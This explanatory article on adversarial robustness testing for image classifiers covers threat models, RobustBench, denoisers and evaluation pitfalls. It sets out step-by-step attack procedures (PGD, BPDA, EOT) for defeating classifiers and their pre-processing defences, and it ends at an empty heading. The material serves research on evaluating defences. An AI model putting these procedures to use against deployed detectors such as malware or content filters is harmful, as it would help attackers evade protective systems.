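# Pre-processing, denoisers and the threat model in tests of adversarial robustness

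## What does a robustness score measure?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. An altered input that makes it fail is called an adversarial example. The term dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an alteration too slight for a person to notice could arbitrarily change a neural network's prediction for a test image. Spam filters, malware detectors and voice assistants have the same weakness, but most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes. To measure robustness, researchers attack a classifier on a set of test images and report the share it still classifies correctly.

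Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a panda to an online service that names the animal in a picture. The service shrinks the photograph to a standard size, perhaps compresses it or removes noise, and passes the result to a classifier. An attacker wants the service to misname a picture that any person would still recognize as a panda. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses a panda to illustrate adversarial examples, where the original and altered pictures can look identical to the eye but get different labels from the network.

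### Perturbations and budgets

In the usual 8-bit format, the photograph is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A perturbation is the list of amounts that the attacker adds to these values. A norm measures the perturbation's size as a single number. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size that the test allows, and a perturbation within this limit is called norm-bounded. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an input x′ as an adversarial example, for a natural input x and a distance D, if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. Some researchers also require that the model classified x correctly.

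The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Under the common budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞, the attacker may change every value in the photograph, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. On the scale from 0 to 1 that most software uses, the same limit is about 0.031. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change some values more by changing others less. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour images in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each. A typical ℓ2 budget for it is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, which allows a change of about 127 steps in one value, or a little over 2 steps in every value.

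In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple account of why such small changes can matter. In a model that computes a weighted sum w·x of its inputs, a perturbation η adds w·η to the sum. If the attacker sets each entry of η to +ε or −ε, matching the sign of the weight, the sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ size of η is still ε however large n is, so in a picture with thousands of values, many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the sum. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. With an ε of 0.007, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a picture. On that network's internal number scale, 0.007 was the smallest step in an 8-bit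 image, so the scale is needed to interpret the size of the perturbation.

### One accuracy for the model, another for the pipeline

Write f for the classifier, x for an image and y for its correct label. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images for which f(x) = y. Robust accuracy is stricter:

robust accuracy of f = share of pairs (x, y) for which f(z) = y for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

One bad z within the budget is enough to lose the image. The service in the example does not run f on the upload, however. It runs f on T(x), where T stands for all the pre-processing. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, define the robust accuracy of such a pipeline accordingly:

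robust accuracy of f(T(·)) = share of pairs (x, y) for which f(T(z)) = y for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

The two formulas define different quantities because T changes the set of images that the attacker can cause f to receive. One pre-processing step that Chen and colleagues study rounds each value to the nearest of a few levels. With only two levels, 0 and 255, the values 40 and 48 both become 0, so a perturbation of 8 steps disappears. But the values 125 and 133 become 0 and 255, so a perturbation of the same size grows to the full range. The robust accuracy of f at 8/255 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the robust accuracy of f(T(·)) at 8/255, which has to be measured by attacking the whole pipeline.

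### How an attack searches

The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. PGD needs a loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. For the panda photograph and an ℓ∞ budget, it runs as follows.

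1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the photograph.
2. Run the model on this copy and compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for every value in the image whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project: set any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value, and keep everything between 0 and 255.
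5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with xₜ for the copy after t rounds and Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

With ε = 8, α = 2 and no random start, a value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of the full size ε. To attack a pipeline, the attacker replaces f(xₜ) with f(T(xₜ)), so the gradient has to pass back through T. If T rounds, attackers use a differentiable stand-in (BPDA), and if T contains randomness, they average over many runs (EOT).

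*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, a search for the smallest change that flips the label, and a random search that uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds, and it has no settings for the user to tune.

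### Why the score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy depends on how the model classifies every z within the budget. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, each of 3,072 values has up to 17 allowed settings, so the number of candidate images has about 3,780 digits, far too many to try them all. An attack that finds one misclassified candidate proves that the model is not robust on that image, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is robust, since a better search might succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore at least as high as true robust accuracy, and it can only fall as attacks improve.

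Mądry and colleagues' results for a single CIFAR-10 model show the effect. They trained the model on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, and attacked it at ε = 8 throughout.

| Attack | Network used to build the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | the model itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the model itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the model itself | 45.8% |
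| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The model is the same in every row. A researcher who had stopped at FGSM would have reported a score ten points too high. The same kind of network reached 95.2% with ordinary training, so the top row shows that the defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs by about 8 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues point out that any such loss may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm.

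The error can be far larger than ten points. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. (In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of an attack that needs much more computation.) A model by Pang and colleagues classified 89.48% of test images correctly under one of the two PGD versions and 0% under the other, which uses a different loss and aims at specific wrong classes. The published figure was 31.4%. Croce and Hein found that such gaps can arise when a model is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. On another model with this problem, they divided the output scores by a constant, and PGD began to work again. Dividing the scores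 this way changes no decision, so it can't make the model less robust.

Different attacks also succeed on different images, so a sound combined score counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. In the same tests, one CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 31.19% under the best single attack and 29.35% under the four attacks combined.

A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but only for models that suit the available proof techniques. Croce and Hein mention one such model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A proof guarantees at least 93.32% and AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. Most models have only an upper bound.

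### The five choices in a threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An untargeted attacker succeeds if the model gives the panda any wrong label, while a targeted attacker needs a specific one. A threat model also specifies what the attacker may change, where in the pipeline, by how much, with what knowledge and in how many tries. For example, the 45.8% in the table holds for an attacker who may change every value of the image given to the model by up to 8 steps, knows all the model's weights, and runs 20 rounds of PGD.

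In the standard test, the attacker may change any or all of the pixel values in an image. An attacker with a printer might instead put a sticker next to the panda, and one with an image editor might rotate the picture. Neither change has to be small in ℓ∞ or ℓ2. For malware, the natural rule is that the altered program must still do its damage.

The choice that published tests most often leave unstated is where in the pipeline the attacker can make changes. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021) distinguish an attacker who can modify the output of the pre-processing from one who can modify only its input, and consider the latter more realistic. The person uploading the panda controls the file, not the shrunken array that the classifier receives. When they put simple smoothing filters between four standard attacks and the classifier, the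 attacks lost much of their effect. They proposed that attackers overcome this by accounting for the filter when building the attack, so the result is not evidence that filters stop attackers who do.

The budget needs a norm, a scale and a point of measurement. It should also not exceed half the pixel range, because Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can shift each pixel by more than that can turn every picture into uniform grey. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 16 models against 15 attacks and found that the ranking of two defences could change with the budget or the number of attack rounds. They recommend reporting curves over a range of budgets instead of a single figure.

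"Tries" can mean computation or queries. An attacker who has a copy of the model can run PGD privately for as long as they like. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues reduced their model's accuracy under attack from 93.2% to 89.3% by going from 40 rounds and one random start to 100 rounds and 20 starts. An attacker who has access only to the online service must send a query for each attempt, and the operator can count, charge for or block those queries. AutoAttack's random search makes up to 5,000 queries per image, which is trivial in a laboratory but might be conspicuous on a commercial account.

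### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. Black-box attackers lack this access. Some can query the service and read the probabilities it returns, while others get only the final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) showed that the label alone can be enough. Its Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and reduces the alteration step by step while the answer stays wrong. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the altered image also fools the original model. The panda service is a plausible target for such attacks. Ilyas and colleagues mounted a black-box attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image classifier, as *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) recounts.

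The last rows of the table show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Accuracy after seven rounds of PGD was 50.0% when Mądry and colleagues computed gradients on the model itself, and 86.0% when they computed them on a copy with ordinary training. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers mostly test in the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate estimate. True white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack in a test, Carlini and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the gradients were misleading and the white-box figure is too high.

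An attacker may know every weight of f without knowing that the service applies T first. In this defence-unaware attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on f, and the tester measures how often f(T(·)) still answers correctly. Chen and colleagues call this setting grey-box. An adaptive attacker knows about T and designs the attack against f(T(·)). Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it, and call resistance to them a bare minimum. Their reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. This allows the defender to hide random numbers drawn afresh for each upload, but not the fact that the service compresses its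 images.

The same demand appears in recent work on other kinds of system, such as world models, which predict how an environment will develop. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) classes any study that tests a fixed perturbation against a fixed defence as non-adaptive. It says such a study cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying.

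## Why do standard tests use small perturbations and leave pre-processing out?

In most published tests, the attacker changes a test image by at most ε, usually measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and passes the result directly to the classifier. Researchers call the set of images within this limit a norm ball. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this setup in well over fifty papers on defences. It has practical advantages, but it describes few real attackers and leaves out the resizing, compression and denoising that a deployed system applies before classification.

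### How the norm ball became the standard

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described a surprising property of image classifiers and, as Gilmer and colleagues point out in their 2018 critique, offered no security motivation. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned the observation into a measurement, the error rate within a norm ball. The critique, which Goodfellow co-wrote, describes that measurement as a toy problem. The three chose it because it was easy to evaluate, rather than basing it on a study of attackers, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems.

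Mądry and colleagues then supplied a stronger attack, PGD, and a defence that held up, adversarial training. They also published their models, which became a common target for new attacks. Most other defences of the time did worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of the nine defences it examined from a single conference. Its title refers to defences that make standard gradient-based attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that this and two other studies had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported.

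By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) responded with *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard. They run AutoAttack on each model themselves, with fixed perturbation limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. If someone else's attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard shows the lower figure.

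### Reasons for using a norm ball

A tester needs to know the correct label for every altered image. If the limit on perturbations is small enough, the tester can assume that an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda and reuse the original label. Without this assumption, a person would have to look at every candidate image that an attack produces.

The norm ball is also convenient to search because the projection step of PGD is simple. There is no comparable formula for pulling an image back into the set of pictures that a person would call a panda. But Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy in a norm ball is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

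Fixed budgets let researchers compare defences from different groups, and Gilmer and colleagues concede that such quantifiable rules encouraged follow-up work. There is also a logical argument for starting small. Write Δ for the set of changes allowed in the test and Δ′ for a wider set that contains it:

if Δ ⊆ Δ′, then robust accuracy over Δ′ ≤ robust accuracy over Δ

An attacker who is allowed a wider range of changes can still use every small perturbation that defeats the model. If a model keeps 44% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, it can do no better against an attacker who can also rotate the picture. Croce and colleagues therefore call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

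The argument holds only if the wider set contains the whole norm ball. Someone who can only put a sticker next to the panda cannot shift every pixel by 8 steps, so a failure at 8/255 doesn't show that a sticker would fool the classifier. It also requires both tests to use the same system, so it doesn't apply when one tests the classifier f and the other tests the pipeline f(T(·)).

### The entry conditions of RobustBench

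Croce and colleagues accept a model only if its forward pass, the computation from input to decision, meets three conditions. Each excludes some common forms of pre-processing.

| Condition | Problem for standard attacks if a model violates it | Pre-processing that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero | PGD has no direction to move in, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker | Rounding to a few levels; standard JPEG compression, which includes rounding |
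| The forward pass is deterministic | Gradients are noisy, and one image can get different labels in different runs | Random resizing or padding; purifiers that add random noise |
| The forward pass contains no optimisation loop | Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive | Purifiers that search for the closest image a generative model can produce |

Attackers can overcome these obstacles with BPDA, EOT and, for optimisation loops, hand-designed loss functions. But someone has to adapt these tools to each defence, so a low score may reflect a weak defence or a skilled attacker. Croce and colleagues chose reliable scores over accepting every defence. They acknowledge that this choice may bias the leaderboard, and promised to lift the conditions if a reliable standard test appeared for the excluded defences.

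Excluding a denoiser therefore doesn't show that it fails, although Croce and colleagues say that defences of these kinds often only make gradient-based attacks harder. Some denoisers, such as a fixed blur or an ordinary trained denoising network, can meet all three conditions, and the tester can then treat f(T(·)) as a single model. AutoAttack can still give misleading results when the front end is differentiable.

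A benchmark can include pre-processing. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models, including some that used JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction (which rounds pixel values), or random resizing with padding, and found that adversarially trained models were the most robust. They also found that randomised defences generally resisted query-based black-box attacks better than other defences did. Croce and colleagues object that this benchmark left out some of the best defences and attacks, and that it sometimes gave a defence a higher score than the defence's original paper had.

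The three conditions Croce and colleagues listed with their software were the same in May 2026 as in 2020. Research on purifiers suggests why. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a paper on one such defence, cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences. It uses 200 steps of PGD with EOT over 20 runs for its main tests, but AutoAttack for comparisons with adversarial training. Researchers still have no single attack that they trust for both kinds of defence.

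Scores for the models that qualify have risen slowly. In late 2020, the top robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) was 65.87% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and Mądry and colleagues' model scored 44.04%. By May 2026, the best model in the software collection, which dates from 2024, reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models in this category of the leaderboard, none of them published after 2024.

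*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely adopted framework of its kind, but notes that the ranked entries differ in network design, training budget and use of synthetic data. A higher rank may therefore come from a larger network or more data rather than a better defence method.

### Few attackers have to make tiny changes

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need undetectable changes, and found no convincing example. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match must evade a copyright detector, but viewers will put up with cropping or a large border. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything.

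Even an attacker who wants to hide the change has little reason to stay within a norm ball. A one-pixel sideways shift is hard to notice, but for most pictures it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues also examine the popular example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no machine learning and works in any light. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows them over.

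They tried two such unsubtle attacks on the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ ball. Changing only background pixels, so that the digit stayed readable, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six queries. These attacks leave the norm ball, so they don't contradict the original claim, but they show how narrow that claim is.

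The simplest attack in the critique is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images and waits for the model to misclassify one. A defence that lowers clean accuracy, as adversarial training does, makes this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that designers should assume a loss of clean accuracy makes a system less secure.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper includes his objection. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The right trade-off then depends on how often attackers appear. According to the paper, one adversarially trained model is worth its lower accuracy on clean inputs only if at least 7.1% of inputs come from attackers who follow the assumed threat model.

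The RobustBench figures allow the same calculation. Its undefended reference model has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. If a share p of all inputs are attacks at 8/255, the leading robust model makes fewer errors overall when

93.68(1 − p) + 73.71p > 94.78(1 − p)

which holds for p above about 1.5%. The two networks differ in size, and a better undefended network would raise the threshold. The calculation also gives no credit or blame for attacks outside the norm ball, which are the ones that Gilmer and colleagues consider likely.

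### Whether real attackers use gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) criticise the attack method that researchers assume more than the perturbation budget. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. Their evidence includes three case studies, a review of papers from leading security conferences, and an analysis of a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. They want threat models to account for the cost of an attack.

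*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and others for the stronger claim that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because people can't always tell from an altered input how it was made. The documented simple attacks therefore support the argument better than the lack of evidence for sophisticated ones does.

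*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the six most studied kinds of attack with the answers of 271 practitioners and found that all six threat models apply somewhere in industry. But it found that researchers often assume attackers have information that they rarely would, and often study models in isolation although companies use them inside larger pipelines. In a talk on attacks that matter, Carlini (2021) listed an unknown image-processing pipeline among the conditions that an attack on a real system might face.

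### The norm ball as a minimal test

Defenders of the standard rules can accept much of this criticism. They treat the norm ball as a minimal test case, not a description of real attackers. If changing every pixel by at most 8 steps makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, the classifier has not learned to recognize pandas as people do, whether or not anyone exploits the error. In a footnote to the critique, Goodfellow similarly defends work on small perturbations as basic research that may later help security. Croce and colleagues add uses outside security, such as making models easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks.

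This defence justifies the test but limits what a good score means. Researchers originally hoped that solutions to the toy problem would generalise. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions so far optimise the measurement directly and don't seem to work under other threat models. A low score is therefore good evidence that f has a weakness, but a high score is evidence only about robustness under the tested norm and budget.

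### Small changes that alter the correct label

The minimal test depends on the assumption that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this assumption can fail. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not a person's. They studied the reverse, an invariance-based adversarial example, which changes the person's answer but not the model's. With O for the label that people give, it is an image x* that satisfies

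‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x*) = f(x) and O(x*) ≠ O(x)

Robust accuracy counts a model as correct only if it gives the original label to every image in the norm ball. If a perturbation within the ball changes an image's true class, the model must misclassify that image to be counted as correct.

To find these images, Tramèr and colleagues took a handwritten digit from MNIST and looked for a similar digit of another class. They rotated and shifted the second digit to match the first, then altered the first to look more like the second, within the budget. They also made 50 examples by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people labelled altered and original digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, or 102 of the 255 brightness steps, the automated attack succeeded on 37% of images and the manual one on 88%.

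They then tested a model mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set at this budget. It gave the automated examples their original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of them. On the manual examples, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label even when that label no longer fits the picture.

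Robust training also made this problem worse. On the automatically generated examples to which people gave a new label at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time and Mądry and colleagues' model 0% of the time.

A budget of 102 steps is far above the usual 8 for colour photographs, so the result doesn't invalidate the RobustBench scores. But changes much closer to 8 steps can also mislead people. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 steps reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and an ImageNet example in which a change of 16 steps made a cat look like a shower curtain. A lower budget reduces this risk but excludes more changes that people would not notice.

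A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. If a measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, a program could match people's labels on every image by copying the label of the nearest labelled one.

### Three errors about pre-processing

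The standard test feeds images directly to f, so its results are easy to misapply to a system that processes images first. Misapplying them to the panda service from the previous section can make the service seem either more or less robust than it is.

A researcher who runs PGD on f and defeats it on every photograph has shown that f is fragile. The attack endangers the service only if it also survives the real pipeline, which shrinks each upload before f receives it. If shrinking averages two neighbouring pixels, and the attack raised one by 8 steps and lowered the other by 8, the changes cancel out. Ignoring the shrinking therefore overstates the risk from that attack. The service may still be unsafe, because another attacker could design a pattern that survives the shrinking.

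The operator might make the opposite error by adding a denoiser, running the same altered photographs through it, and crediting it with the recovered accuracy. The attacker built those perturbations without knowing about the denoiser, so the test doesn't show how well it would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it. Nor is a defense proven robust because a better attack is hard to build. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies purifiers based on image compression, warns that diffusion purifiers are hard to attack in a test because they require so much computation, but that an attacker with enough resources should still be able to get past them.

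Pre-processing can also reduce robustness. Rounding to two levels, as described earlier, can enlarge a perturbation. Shrinking an image allows image-scaling attacks, in which a picture looks different after the service resizes it. A test of f alone cannot reveal either weakness, because it never runs the pre-processing.

Some pre-processing also lowers accuracy on clean images. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, the undefended ImageNet model classified 78.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 77.3% for the model with JPEG compression and 61.8% for the one with bit-depth reduction. An attacker who uploads random unaltered photographs would need about 4.5 tries on average to find an error in the undefended model, and about 2.6 in the one with bit-depth reduction.

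## Why do simple denoisers fail against an attacker who knows about them?

A denoiser has to leave the panda recognizable, so it can remove only some of the changes an attacker might make to the photograph. An attacker who doesn't know about the denoiser usually uses part of the perturbation budget on changes that it removes, while one who does know can use the whole budget on changes that get through. In 2018, such adaptive attacks reduced the accuracy of several promising denoisers to 0%.

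### How denoisers remove a perturbation

Bit-depth reduction is the rounding described earlier. With 4 bits per value there are 16 levels, spaced 17 brightness steps apart, so rounding removes most changes of one or two steps.

JPEG compression splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to finely striped. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, rather than the value of each pixel, to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns because people notice them less. If the step is 16, strengths of 43 and 46 both become 48.

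A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel's value with a weighted mean of the values around it, and a median filter replaces it with the middle value. These smoothing filters largely cancel out changes that alternate between up and down from pixel to pixel.

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) added two more elaborate methods. Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps so that the picture becomes as smooth as possible. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, so none of the attacker's pixels remain, but the attacker still influences which patches it uses. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that the first method is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for every image, and that quilting lowers accuracy on clean images.

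A trained denoiser is a neural network that learns from pairs of clean and attacked images to estimate the perturbation and subtract it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained one to match the pixels of the clean image. At a budget of 16 steps, it removed over 60% of the average pixel difference, but the classifier's accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 14.4% without a denoiser. The small perturbation that remained grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it changed the answer.

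Liao and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser to match the classifier's response instead of the pixels. With D for the denoiser, x* for the attacked image and f_l for the output of a late layer of the classifier, the training loss is

L = ‖f_l(D(x*)) − f_l(x)‖₁

Training the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) leaves the classifier's weights fixed. HGD raised accuracy under attack from 14.5% to 75.2% at 4 steps and from 14.4% to 69.2% at 16, while lowering accuracy on clean images by 0.5 percentage points. Its output was further from the clean image, pixel by pixel, than the attacked input was. HGD works partly by adding its own perturbation that helps the classifier. A version of it came first among 107 teams in a 2017 contest organised by Google Brain.

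All these figures come from attacks built without the denoiser. Liao and colleagues call their main test white-box because the attacker knows the classifier's weights, but they concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word.

### A denoiser that averages pairs of pixels

A picture with four pixels is enough to show what changes when the attacker knows about the denoiser. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score

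s(x) = w·x − 0.48, with w = (1, −0.5, 1, −0.5)

and answers "panda" if the score is positive and "gibbon" if it is negative. The clean input is x = (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4), which has a score of 0.02. The denoiser g replaces both values in each adjacent pair with their mean. It leaves the clean input unchanged because the values within each pair are already equal. The attacker may change each value by up to ε = 0.03.

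| Perturbation | Score without the denoiser | Score with the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (−0.03, +0.03, −0.03, +0.03), built on the bare classifier | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| (−0.03, −0.03, −0.03, −0.03), built through the denoiser | −0.01 | −0.01 |

An attacker who targets the bare classifier moves each value by 0.03 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.03 × (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.09. But the two changes in each pair are opposite, so averaging cancels them, and the pipeline still outputs "panda".

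An attacker who knows about the averaging can work out the weights of the whole pipeline. Averaging replaces the two weights of a pair, 1 and −0.5, with an effective weight of 0.25 on each pixel. All four effective weights are positive, so the best attack lowers every value by 0.03. The score falls by 0.03 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.03, and the pipeline outputs "gibbon".

The denoiser has cut the attack's largest possible effect from 0.09 to 0.03, so an image with a clean score of 0.05 would now survive. An image with a score of 0.02 can still be made to fail, but the perturbation must now be slightly above 0.02 instead of slightly above 0.0067.

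The same calculation works for any linear denoiser. If the denoiser multiplies the picture by a matrix A, the pipeline's weights are Aᵀw, and the attacker can shift the score by ε‖Aᵀw‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of those weights. This shift is zero only if all the weights are zero, and then the score no longer depends on the picture. So a linear denoiser that blocked every perturbation would also leave this classifier unable to recognize pandas.

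### BPDA: an attack through steps that have no useful gradient

Averaging is differentiable, so PGD can compute the pipeline's gradient directly, but rounding makes that gradient zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker chooses a differentiable function h that approximates the denoiser g, and starts from a copy x₀ of the photograph. Each round t has four steps.

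1. Run the real denoiser on the current copy: u = g(xₜ).
2. Run the classifier on u and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to u.
3. Pass this gradient back through h instead of g.
4. Use the result as the gradient in an ordinary PGD step.

The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Step 3 then does nothing, and the attacker uses

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

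The gradient is only approximate, so BPDA often needs more rounds than ordinary PGD. Step 1 has to use the real denoiser. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the stand-in there as well, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

The identity function fails as a stand-in for the denoiser in the four-pixel example, even though a denoiser should return almost the same picture. The attacker obtains the gradient w instead of the correct (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and so moves towards (−0.03, +0.03, −0.03, +0.03), which averaging deletes. The score ends at 0.02 however many rounds the attack runs, and a tester who tried only this attack would wrongly report that the pipeline was robust.

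The identity stand-in gives the wrong gradient here, even though g(x) equals x exactly for the clean input and the usual justification therefore seems to hold. A gradient depends on how the output changes, and averaging removes any difference within a pair, while the identity function keeps it. The example is extreme because the two weights in every pair have opposite signs. If they had the same sign, the identity stand-in would give the right direction, which helps explain why it often works on real pictures. Testers can avoid the problem by using the true gradient wherever one exists and a better stand-in elsewhere.

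### EOT: an attack on randomised pre-processing

A service might resize each upload by a random amount, so an attack built for one size may fail at another. An attacker can instead use expectation over transformation (EOT) to look for a perturbation that works on average across the random sizes. We write t_θ for the pre-processing with random setting θ. In each round, the attacker does the following.

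1. Draw m random settings θ₁, …, θₘ from the distribution that the defence uses.
2. For each setting, run the whole pipeline f(t_θ(xₜ)) and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to xₜ.
3. Average the m gradients.
4. Use the average as the gradient in a PGD step, and draw new settings for the next round.

As a formula, with the same symbols as for PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(t_θⱼ(xₜ)), y) ) )

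If the transformation also rounds, the attacker uses BPDA within step 2. To use EOT, the attacker needs to know the range of possible settings and their probabilities, but not which one the service will draw for a particular upload.

### The defences that fell in 2018

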